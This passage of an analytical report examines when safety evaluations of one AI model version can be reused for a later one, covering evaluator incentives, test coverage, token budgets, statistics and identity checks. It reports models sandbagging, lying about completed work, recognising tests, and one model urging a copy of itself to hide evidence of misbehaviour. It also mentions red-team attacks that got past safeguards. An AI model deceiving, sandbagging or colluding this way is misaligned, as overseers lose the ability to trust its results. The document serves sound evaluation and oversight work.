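The bank's evaluator may have been completely independent of A's developer, but it wasn't looking for this problem. A developer's own security staff, by contrast, can have a strong reason to find dangerous abilities before criminals do, but an employer who would rather they found none.

Definitions of independence cover who an evaluator answers to, but not whether it had reason to look for a particular problem. The EU's Code of Practice describes evaluators as "independent external" if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or for their management, and if the developer doesn't control their conclusions or recommendations. Brundage and colleagues define independence similarly, and don't count a company's internal auditors as independent even if they are separate from its product teams.

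The function of an assessment is a better guide to motive. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, distinguishes three functions:

- *Confirmation*, in which outsiders check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its whole argument.
- *Robustness*, in which outsiders test the safety claims with methods of their own, including attacks on the safeguards.
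- *Supplementation*, in which outsiders lend expertise or staff to the developer's internal assessment.

Robustness work comes closest to hostile questioning, so a clean result from it is usually the best candidate for reuse. Evaluators doing confirmation work can be just as suspicious, but more of the developer's reasoning than of the model. The Forum notes that a review of methods can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the tests.

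OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, then asked outside reviewers to criticise its method, because few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company published which recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. A later developer could reuse the reviewers' judgement that the method was sound, but the reviewers didn't independently measure what the model could do.

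Supplementation is the weakest basis for reuse. The Forum describes it as designing specialised tests or adding capacity more than evaluating safety claims. A biologist who helps a developer write its test questions doesn't thereby endorse the developer's conclusions. If a developer states in a system card only that a model underwent "external testing", readers can't tell which of these functions the outsiders performed.

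### Payment and repeat business

An evaluator can start with a good motive and later gain a reason to look less hard. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for METR and Apollo, propose several rules to prevent this. Auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess, their pay should never depend on the results, and they should avoid relying on any one client for a material share of their revenue. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but frontier AI has so few developers that an auditor might struggle to stay under it.

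OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This policy addresses the most obvious problem, payment for favorable results, but an evaluator may still expect future work to depend on such results. Refusing payment doesn't help much, because even an unpaid evaluator needs access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger that access.

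Brundage and colleagues would like someone other than the audited company to choose the auditor. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for the audit instead. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, but Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well the alternatives work and didn't recommend one.

They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. This is difficult because there are few experts, so they suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such tie.

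A financial tie to the developer gives an evaluator a reason to find no problems, so it weakens old clean results much more than old reports of problems. If a paid evaluator reported a serious fault anyway, the payment if anything makes the report more believable.

### California's register of auditors

California has made some of these ideas law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry can't be left to "simply grade its own homework".

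From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A later executive order moved some deadlines about a year earlier. Auditors can't take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company in the past 12 months. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would greatly help a successor.

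According to a digest of the bill that CalMatters published before the signing, auditors also may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. Those who break the rules can lose their place on the register.

The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so many tests of a model's abilities probably fall outside it. It doesn't require anyone to get an audit, but having one can reduce a company's legal liability. Companies therefore have a reason to want an audit, and to want one that finds no problems.

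The rule that auditors may not evaluate their own prior work could make reuse harder. It is presumably meant for auditors who helped to design the controls they are checking, which is sensible. But if the state reads it broadly, it might stop an auditor from reviewing whether its own old findings still apply to a new version, even though that auditor is often the best qualified to do so. Also, a registered auditor with no conflicts of interest may still have had no reason to look for a particular fault.

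### Which findings readers get to see

OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish about their work, to protect confidential information and check the facts. Both aims are legitimate, and OpenAI names reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after such a review. But readers can't see reports that were never published, or what an evaluator left out to get approval.

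Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published limit what evaluators can say about snapshots. One makes everything an assessor discovers by using a model that isn't yet public confidential, and expressly includes snapshots. Another lets researchers publish results from a publicly available version without the same approval. Under terms like these, an evaluator can discuss the released version more freely than the snapshot, which may be the only version it tested. Some of the confidentiality duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, but the evaluator may no longer exist by then.

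The developer also decides which evaluations to cite. Imagine that a model has a serious fault, and that each of five evaluators has an even chance of missing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports a clean result is:

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

A developer who cites only that evaluator can describe its work accurately and still mislead readers. The Frontier Model Forum lists such selective use of evidence among the common flaws in safety arguments. Reuse makes this selection easier because the developer can choose among versions as well as evaluators.

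Developers could address this by listing every outside evaluation they commissioned for a line of models, including unfinished ones, and saying which results they aren't publishing. Brundage and colleagues favour standard contract terms, partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They note that developers sometimes don't even disclose who their evaluators are.

### The argument that reputation keeps evaluators honest

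An evaluator might answer that its reputation is its main asset, and that risking it to please one client would be foolish. Apollo's dealings with Anthropic provide some evidence for this. Its advice about the early Opus 4 didn't stop Anthropic from working with it again, and Apollo later refused to assess Opus 4.6. Contracts can also help by guaranteeing the evaluator's right to publish, fixing its fee in advance and letting it choose its own methods.

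An evaluator's concern for its reputation is a good reason not to dismiss paid evaluations, but it protects against some failings better than others. Someone may find out if an evaluator invents a result, but probably nobody will learn that it didn't look very hard if the developer replaces the model four months later. A missed fault damages the evaluator's reputation only if people discover it and trace it back to the evaluator's test.

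An evaluator that later closed is harder to judge. If it expected to close, it had less reputation to protect, but it also had no future access to lose, so it might have been more candid than usual. A reader would need to know when the evaluator realised it was closing, and even then could argue either way.

### When the developer reruns the outsider's test

If the original evaluator is unavailable but its tasks are still available, the developer may run them on the new version. The tasks still reflect what the outside evaluator had reason to look for, but the developer now decides everything else, including how many attempts to allow, which harness to use and which odd runs to discard. This may include the scoring, as with the benchmark on which Anthropic's model judged its own attacks.

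The developer also can't easily reproduce what a motivated outsider does between the tests. An evaluator who sees a model partly succeed in a strange way will often invent a new task to investigate. Someone working through an inherited list of tasks has less reason to do this, and may not recognise what the original evaluator would have found strange. If the developer has had the tasks for a while, some of them may also be in the training data.

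The rerun may be better in some respects. A developer usually has more computing power than an outsider, knows its model better and can switch off the safeguards, so it can probably get closer to the model's limits if it wants to find them. But readers can't tell from a low score whether the developer wanted to find them.

A developer's result is easier to believe when it makes the developer look bad. *Rule 804* has a separate exception for statements that so damaged the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. A developer is in a similar position when it reruns an outsider's test and reports that its new model is more deceptive than the old one. This reasoning is weaker for tests of ability, because a high score in hacking or biology also advertises how capable the model is.

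A developer that reports such a rerun should describe it as its own run of the evaluator's test, not as a third-party result. It can make the score more credible by having another outsider repeat part of the work. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors who replicate a developer's tests usually focus on results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold. In a rerun, unexpectedly low scores deserve the same attention, because a developer has the least reason to question them.

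## Whether the earlier tests cover the later version

Even an evaluator with every reason to find a problem may run tests that miss it. Before reusing the result, the developer of B has to compare what the old tests covered with what it now wants to claim. The simplest way is to list both in a table.

### Building a coverage table

The first step is to split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately, and give each part a row. The columns describe the old test:

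- *Tasks*: what the model had to do.
- *Access*: which versions the evaluator had, and how much of their workings it could see or change.
- *Harness*: the software that ran the model.
- *Budget*: the tokens allowed per attempt and the number of attempts.
- *Safeguard setting*: which refusals, filters and monitors were on.
- *Attack effort*: how long people tried to get past the safeguards, and how skilled they were.

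Most of these columns match the details that OpenAI wants every evaluation report to include.

Suppose a developer releases an imaginary successor to GPT-5.5 that can direct a team of copies of itself. It wants to claim that customers can't use this model to take over a defended company network or an industrial control system. The only outside evidence is UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.5, as OpenAI describes it in that model's system card. The table would look like this:

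| Part of the claim | Tasks | Access | Harness | Budget | Safeguard setting | Attack effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't take over a defended company network | **Empty**: the simulated network had no defensive tools | Launch checkpoint, and one with reduced refusals | **Empty** | 100 million tokens, 10 attempts | **Empty**: either checkpoint may have run | Not relevant |
| It can't take over an industrial control system | One simulated system | Same two checkpoints | **Empty** | 100 million tokens; attempts **empty** | **Empty** | Not relevant |
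| Its safeguards stop an expert who wants help with an attack | Malicious requests that OpenAI supplied, some over many turns | Version with safeguards | Custom-built for the attack | **Empty** | Early configuration; final one **empty** | Six hours to find an attack that worked on every request |
| The same holds when it directs copies of itself | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |

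An empty cell means only that the published record doesn't contain the information. UK AISI may know which harness it used, and could be asked by phone if the people who ran the test still work there. The bottom row can't be filled this way because nobody ran that test.

In the top row, the nearest test is, if anything, evidence against the claim. GPT-5.5 completed the undefended network at least once. In OpenAI's own tests, it also passed a scenario that required getting past intrusion-detection software, which the two earlier models in the comparison failed. So the developer's own findings are still worth checking when outside evidence is missing.

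The row on industrial control systems looks better covered than it is. GPT-5.5 failed that test, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that Mythos Preview failed the same kind of simulation because it got stuck in the office network. It never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking such equipment. If GPT-5.5 stopped in a similar place, the test covered only the steps before the attack on the equipment.

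The safeguards row has a different problem, which is that UK AISI could not check the final safeguards. OpenAI changed them after UK AISI found its attack, but the version it supplied to UK AISI had a configuration error. Other outside testers tried their own attacks, and OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every serious attack they had verified. That is useful evidence, but blocking known attacks is easier than blocking new ones.

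Tests by other evaluators can go in their own rows. Irregular also tested GPT-5.5, which solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios. But filling gaps in UK AISI's row with Irregular's harness or someone else's budget would be a mistake, because the row would then describe a test that nobody ran.

A developer might object, probably correctly, that no evaluation has ever filled every cell. That is a reason to narrow the claim instead of dropping the evidence. For example, the developer could accurately say that "UK AISI did not see GPT-5.5 complete its simulated industrial system with 100 million tokens per attempt", though that is much less than the developer wanted to say about the successor.

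### Why a strong test can become a weak one

The budget column goes out of date fastest. The gain of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, which OpenAI cites, comes from UK AISI's cyber ranges. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. UK AISI plots the average number of steps a model completes against the tokens it has used, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

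The number of attempts and the token budget varied by model. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each got ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got fifteen attempts with up to 10 million tokens and only five with up to 100 million. GPT-4o never got more than 10 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished this range on a budget below 30 million tokens. Someone who inherited only the 10-million-token runs would therefore have many failures to finish, all at a budget on which no model has finished.

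A token limit that is high enough for testing version A may be too low for version B. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes a wider study of seven benchmarks that found the same pattern. Models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. So even if version A's performance had levelled off by 10 million tokens, version B's might still be rising at that point.

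METR (2026) suggests that the raw score from a test with a reasonable budget is enough if extra spending hardly changes it. If extra spending keeps raising the score, the measure has to take spending into account. An old score that had levelled off is a better candidate for reuse. One that was still rising is a lower bound on what the earlier version could do, so a developer can't use it to show that the later version lacks a capability.

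Prices change too. Irregular found that each success on its long scenarios cost 2.7 times less with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. If the original evaluator picked its budget by asking what a criminal group could afford, the same group can now buy nearly three times as many successes. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success for this reason. If an attack works once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $80, a success costs about $1,600, which many attackers would happily pay. (These prices are invented.)

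The harness can go out of date in the same way. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 does better when the harness condenses the earlier part of a long session and keeps what matters for the task. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model, and might have been unable to tell. The right harness also depends partly on the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation tries each model on a small, separate set of tasks before its main tests, chooses a harness that suits it, and fixes faults that cause spurious failures. An evaluator who runs B in the harness METR chose for A skips these steps, so the harness may not suit B.

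However, OpenAI warns that a safeguard test with too much budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is. For example, a test that costs thousands of dollars per attempt does not test a claim about bored teenagers. The budget should match what the attacker named in the claim could spend, and a developer who reuses an old result should check whether that attacker can now afford more than the evaluator assumed.

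### What the evaluator could see and change

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels for describing an outside evaluator's access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning; use checkpoints and versions without refusal training; switch filters off | Basic facts, such as the system prompt and which dangerous topics the training data included |
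| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model, change how it picks words, and see the probability of each token | Also how the developer ran its own evaluations |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |

If a report omits what an evaluator did, the access level shows what the evaluator could have done. With AL1, evaluators depend heavily on thinking of the right prompts, and earlier research found such methods unreliable for detecting hidden backdoors. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator using AL3-style access on a closed commercial model, so as of January 2026 almost every result available for reuse came from AL1 or AL2.

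Fine-tuning access is particularly valuable for reuse. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for a different reason, that it gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a model can do. An evaluator who can only prompt A learns how A behaves as it is. If the evaluator can also train A on examples of network attacks, and A still fails, the finding accounts for some of the later training that separates A from B. It won't account for all of it, because two weeks of fine-tuning by an evaluator is little compared with three months by the developer.

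Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might be enough when a developer makes a minor update to a model. This seems reasonable if someone has already tested the earlier version in more depth, but it is hard to decide whether an update is minor when the weights have changed.

### With and without safeguards

Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a released product can hide how capable the model is. Suppose A refuses eight of ten hacking tasks and solves one of the two it attempts, scoring 10%. If it had attempted all ten at the same success rate, it would have scored about 50%. The 10% score is therefore poor evidence of what the model can do, though it is good evidence about the product on the day of the test, as long as nobody finds a way past the refusals.

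If a model tested without safeguards fails at a task, that result still counts after the safeguards change. But if it succeeds, the developer needs a separate test to show that the safeguards keep customers from using the ability. The coverage table needs separate rows for tests with and without safeguards, because neither can replace the other.

Evaluators sometimes use both the launch version of a model and a version with reduced refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had both versions of GPT-5.5. Its experts probed the launch version and switched to the other when the launch version refused. This is a sensible way to find out what the model can do in limited time, but a later reader can't easily tell from the results how often a customer would have been refused.

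Even a test meant to run without safeguards may contain refusals. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found refusals and faulty tool use. A failure in the results table may therefore mean that the model couldn't do the task, that it refused, or that a tool broke, and only the transcripts show which.

### What a clean result rules out

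Suppose an evaluator made *n* attempts and the model never succeeded. The true success rate, *p*, might still be above zero. The usual way to express this is the 95% upper limit, the rate at which a clean run of *n* attempts would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When *p* is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

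No successes in 300 attempts therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%. The shortcut gives slightly too high a limit when there are few attempts, so the limits below are calculated with the full formula.

| Attempts without success | 95% upper limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | The bank's single attempts at five intrusion tasks |
| 10 | 26% | GPT-5.4 on UK AISI's 32-step network |
| 16 | 17% | One scenario in OpenAI's own cyber ranges |
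| 300 | 1% | A large test of one behaviour |

Many published cyber results have limits like those in the middle of this table. GPT-5.4 failed all ten attempts at the 32-step network, but a model that could complete it one time in five would also fail all ten about 11% of the time. The GPT-5.5 results also show how uncertain ten attempts are. The system card gives one completed attempt in ten, and UK AISI's later post gives three in ten. Neither source explains the difference, and chance alone could produce it.

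In OpenAI's own ranges, GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario about changing a firewall's rules, GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it. To pass, a model had to succeed at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at this, but a model with a 10% success rate would fail all 16 trials about 19% of the time. A developer who had cited GPT-5.4's failure as evidence that GPT-5.5 would fail too would have been wrong, possibly because of bad luck in a small sample rather than any change in training.

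The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and usually they aren't. METR runs each of its tasks six times. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model's results are mostly all or nothing, running 50 tasks six times each is closer to 50 independent trials than 300. The upper limit is then about 6% instead of 1%.

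If the true success rate is at the 1% limit, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same formula. A clean run of 300 tests therefore gives no reassurance about an attacker who can also make 300 attempts.

Finally, the limit applies only to situations like the ones the evaluator sampled. If all 300 attempts were against networks running Windows, the result is weak evidence about Linux. Attackers make this worse because they look for the situations where the model fails. For safeguards, counting is almost useless. Before UK AISI's experts found their attack on GPT-5.5, someone could have sent the model thousands of ordinary malicious requests and had most of them refused. Those refusals would have been little evidence of what six hours of skilled work could do. For a safeguard claim, the hours and skill in the attack-effort column are much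 more informative than the number of refusals.

These limits were all measured on A, and they hold for B only if B is no more likely to succeed than A, which the old test can't establish.

### Tests that newer models outgrow

A test can become less useful as models improve, even if the test stays the same. METR now warns that its time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks aren't long or hard enough. METR had already noted in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

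UK AISI has reached a similar point with its shorter cyber tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though UK AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. With no limit, success rates are so high that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

A test that B passes easily can still show that B is dangerous, but it can no longer show that B is only slightly stronger than A, or that B is below a dangerous level that lies beyond the top of the test. If A scored 70% and B scores 100%, B might be a little better or much better. Estimates also become less stable near the top of a test. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to a statistical error that lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20% but affected older models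 less. A developer comparing an old published figure for A with a new one for B could mistake part of that correction for a difference between the models.

A later version of a model can complete ranges that an earlier version with the same name could not. UK AISI first reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the simulated industrial system, which was then the only range that no model had completed. A later checkpoint of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, so UK AISI can no longer say that an industrial system is out of reach. The model's success on the 32-step network also rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, though that increase could be chance. UK AISI is now building ranges with active defenders.

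### Leaked tasks

If the tasks or their answers get into B's training data, B may score well by remembering them. An agent that can browse the web may also find the answers during the test. To reduce this risk, Irregular avoids overlap between its private tasks and public ones, as its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains. METR tests open-source models through a hosting company only if the company keeps no data from METR's private tasks.

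How much a leaked test matters depends on the claim it supports. If the claim is that B can't hack, a leak mostly causes false alarms, because it makes B look more capable than it is. If B fails even though it may have seen the answers, that is stronger evidence than usual that it can't hack. A leak does more harm to a claim about B's behavior or safeguards. A model that has seen a well-known test for deception may have learned to behave honestly in that test, and a clean result would then be very weak evidence. Tests of behavior and safeguards therefore have the greatest need to stay secret, and they are also the tests whose good results a developer would most like to reuse.

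OpenAI suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Someone reusing an evaluation should also find out when the tasks became public. If the earlier version finished training before then, its result may still be valid, but the same tasks may be useless for testing a later version that could have trained on them.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness has the same effect as a leak, except that the model doesn't need to have seen the test before. Apollo Research found remarks showing at least moderate awareness of an alignment test in 11.7% of samples from a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.3-Codex, 17.3% from GPT-5.4, and 22.1% from GPT-5.5. A scenario that worked well on the GPT-5.3-Codex checkpoint may work less well on GPT-5.5.

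Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, by scoring below 50%. The model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. This was an improvement on GPT-5, which, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, had sandbagged to avoid losing abilities. But GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising the test in 52% of the samples with the incentive and 0% of those without it, and sometimes identified it as a sandbagging test.

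The gap between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive itself gives the test away. It doesn't show that the model would have sandbagged if it hadn't noticed. In fact, there is some evidence against that. The model gave wrong answers in only 0.4% of the samples, and 48% of the samples contained no clear sign of awareness. Even if every wrong answer came from that 48%, the model was still right in more than 99% of them:

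$$1 - \frac{0.004}{0.48} \approx 0.992$$

So GPT-5.5 also answered correctly when it didn't remark on the test, but it may have recognised the test without saying so. Apollo could count only remarks in the model's written reasoning. The 0% also measures only such remarks, so it doesn't prove that the model took the comparison questions for real use.

We can conclude fairly little about a later version from this result. It shows that one checkpoint didn't sandbag in one family of scenarios, half of which it could identify as tests. If B recognises more of them, or recognises them without saying so, the same clean score would be weaker evidence than it was for GPT-5.5.

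Apollo's other results show how much can depend on a single task. GPT-5.5 showed deception on only one of the tasks designed to reveal it. When asked for a program that was impossible to write, it lied about having finished in 29% of samples, compared with 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 7% for GPT-5.4. The rate fell and then rose across the three versions, so nobody could have predicted the third rate from the first two.

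Evaluators often report such results as comparisons. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. This finding is useful for a single version change. But if each version is compared only with the one before, the risk can rise a little each time without showing up in any single comparison.

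In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed that the model reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore thinks it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional test before release can't settle this, since the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

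## Checking whether the earlier result still holds

Version B may behave differently from version A even if the evaluation of A was thorough, is fully documented, and included tests that cover the claim about B. To find out, someone has to examine B itself. The checks range from comparing two files in a few minutes to paying experts to attack the model for weeks. It makes sense to start with the quick, inexpensive ones, because a bad result there can make the rest unnecessary.

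### Confirming which model is running

B can be A under a new name, and a service that still uses A's name can be running a different model. Anyone with both sets of weights can compare the file hashes, which match only if the files are identical. If the hashes differ, the models may still behave the same, because saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash.

A matching hash doesn't show whether the prompts, filters or serving software around the weights have changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. At their worst, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody identified them for weeks. A hash of the weights presumably wouldn't have revealed them.

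Outsiders who can't see the weights have to compare answers instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out an early way to do this. An auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, and collects several answers from each. The similarity of two answers to a prompt depends on how many positions have the same token in both. Let $S_{TT}$ be the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, $S_{UU}$ between two answers from the unknown service, and $S_{TU}$ between one answer from each. The distance between the models is then:

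$$D = S_{TT} + S_{UU} - 2S_{TU}$$

If the models are the same, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time to see how much it varies by chance alone.

The test detected compression or watermarking 77.4% of the time in the median case, with a 5% false-alarm rate and about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. It could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code by checking how the model continued Wikipedia articles. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services running Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

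The trusted sample can also come from the same service at an earlier date. An evaluator without access to the weights could therefore save a few hundred answers while testing A, and a later evaluator could use them to check whether the service had changed. Saving the answers takes almost no extra work, but it is only possible while A is still available.

### Newer identity tests and their errors

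Chauvin and colleagues made this kind of monitoring much cheaper by using prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words for its answer, because even a tiny change in the weights can change which word it favors. They find these prompts by trial and error, record the model's answers to five of them, and later request three new answers to each.

They compared methods by a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a running cost of about $2 a year, their method scored 0.9, and the next-best method that used only answers scored 0.61. Their method scored 0.87 even when the only change to the model was a single step of fine-tuning. In a separate trial on 53 commercial services, they found lasting changes in eight within 23 days. One of these matched an entry in the host's change log, where the host reported replacing a Mistral model with an entirely different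 one.

A test this sensitive will also detect changes that don't matter for safety. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to detect hosts that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model, while allowing for ordinary differences between honest hosts, such as how much randomness they use in choosing words. Their method scores each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the advertised model, adjusts for anything that shifts the scores of the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look odd.

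With 200 requests, the method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a host swapped 10% of its answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues adjusted the test by Gao and colleagues to tolerate the same honest differences. In the settings where they compared the two, the adjusted test caught none of these swaps.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When one outside host supplied it, the method detected it 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with longer ones. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the rate was never above 7%. This is a problem for reuse because the two models being compared are usually neighbouring releases. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT models without the developer's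 help.

A cooperative host can offer a stronger check. *DiFR* (2025) describes verification with a shared seed, the number that fixes the random choices in text generation. An auditor with the same weights and seed should get nearly the same text, so a different model is much less likely to pass.

Passing an identity test is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, services that used 4-bit weights passed the test when it used short answers, even though heavy compression can badly weaken refusals. A model that behaves differently only on rare prompts would probably also pass.

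### Choosing anchor tasks

If B is a different model, the next step is to rerun some of the original tasks, called anchor tasks, instead of the whole evaluation. The developer learns very little from tasks that are far too hard for both A and B. The best candidates are tasks near the point where the original conclusion would change, such as attacks that A nearly completed or harmful requests that A usually but not always refused.

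Both versions should run under the same configuration, so someone has to run A again instead of relying on its published score.

Testers should also run B a second time with the best setup they can find for it, because the harness chosen for A may not suit B. The matched run helps show what changed between the versions, and the second run gives a better idea of how dangerous B is.

The developer also has to decide how much worse B may be. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of AI models that make decisions, defines this margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and requires researchers to fix it before they see the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, says a margin chosen for a practical reason is easier to defend than a round number.

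Safety researchers already use such margins. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how much the harness affects a model's scores on safety benchmarks. It uses a margin of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference that its authors thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of its 12 comparisons met that margin. On a benchmark of biased answers, two of the three harnesses changed the result by about 8 points. A harness effect that large could easily hide a real difference between A and B or create a false one, so the configurations need to match.

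### A worked example

Suppose the claim is that B's safeguards stop most attacks by unskilled users. The original evaluator concluded that at most 15% of such attacks succeeded against A, and the developer's safety argument holds only if that rate stays below 20%. An increase of less than 5 points would keep it below that limit, so the developer writes down a margin of 5 points. It then makes 400 independent attempts against each version. The safeguards fail in 12% of the attempts on A and 13% of those on B.

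The observed increase is 1 point, but the true increase could be larger. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{400} + \frac{0.13 \times 0.87}{400}} \approx 0.0234$$

For a one-sided 95% upper limit, the developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed increase:

$$0.01 + 1.645 \times 0.0234 \approx 0.048$$

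The limit is about 4.8 points, just inside the margin, so B passes. With only 100 attempts on each version and the same failure rates, the limit would be about 8.7 points, and B would not pass.

| Attempts on each version | 95% upper limit on the increase | 97.5% upper limit | Chance of passing at 95% if both true rates are 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7 points | 10.2 points | 29% |
| 400 | 4.8 points | 5.6 points | 70% |
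| 1,000 | 3.4 points | 3.9 points | 96% |

The middle columns show how much the required confidence level matters. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses the 97.5% limit, and at that level the developer with 400 attempts fails. The developer therefore has to choose the confidence level in advance too, or it could pick whichever one B passes.

The last column shows that even if B is exactly as safe as A, it has a 30% chance of failing a test with 400 attempts. If the developer responds by adding attempts until B passes, a false pass becomes more likely. The developer should plan a large enough test from the start, or treat a second run as a separate test with its own error allowance.

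### Why "no significant difference" proves little

If developers skip the margin and report only that they found no statistically significant difference between A and B, their result may not rule out that B is much worse. It usually means only that the data would not be very surprising if the two versions were the same.

Suppose the safeguards fail in 12 of 100 attempts on A and 20 of 100 on B. The observed failure rate has risen by two thirds, but the *p*-value is about 0.12, which is not significant by the usual standard. Smaller tests are more likely to show "no significant difference", so a developer who relied on this standard would have an incentive to test less.

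Very large tests have the opposite problem, since even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own workings, has more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough to make such an effect significant. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, one harness made a statistically significant difference to the scores, but the difference was within the 2-point margin. A developer who wants to reuse an old result needs to know whether a difference is large enough to matter, which statistical significance doesn't show.

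A developer can report the smallest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does, instead of fixing one beforehand. In the worked example, that margin would be 4.8 points with 400 attempts and 8.7 with 100. Readers can then decide whether an increase of that size would matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses a similar method and cautions that its results rule out larger effects but don't establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand how large a difference would matter.

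*PRISM* (2026), a paper on changing models' internal activity, tested a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell inside the margin, but the paper openly calls this result exploratory and says that nobody has independently shown 7 points to be negligible. A developer with only 100 attempts in the worked example could likewise pass by choosing a 9-point margin after seeing its results, and it should disclose the same limitations.

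### Why repeated attempts count for less

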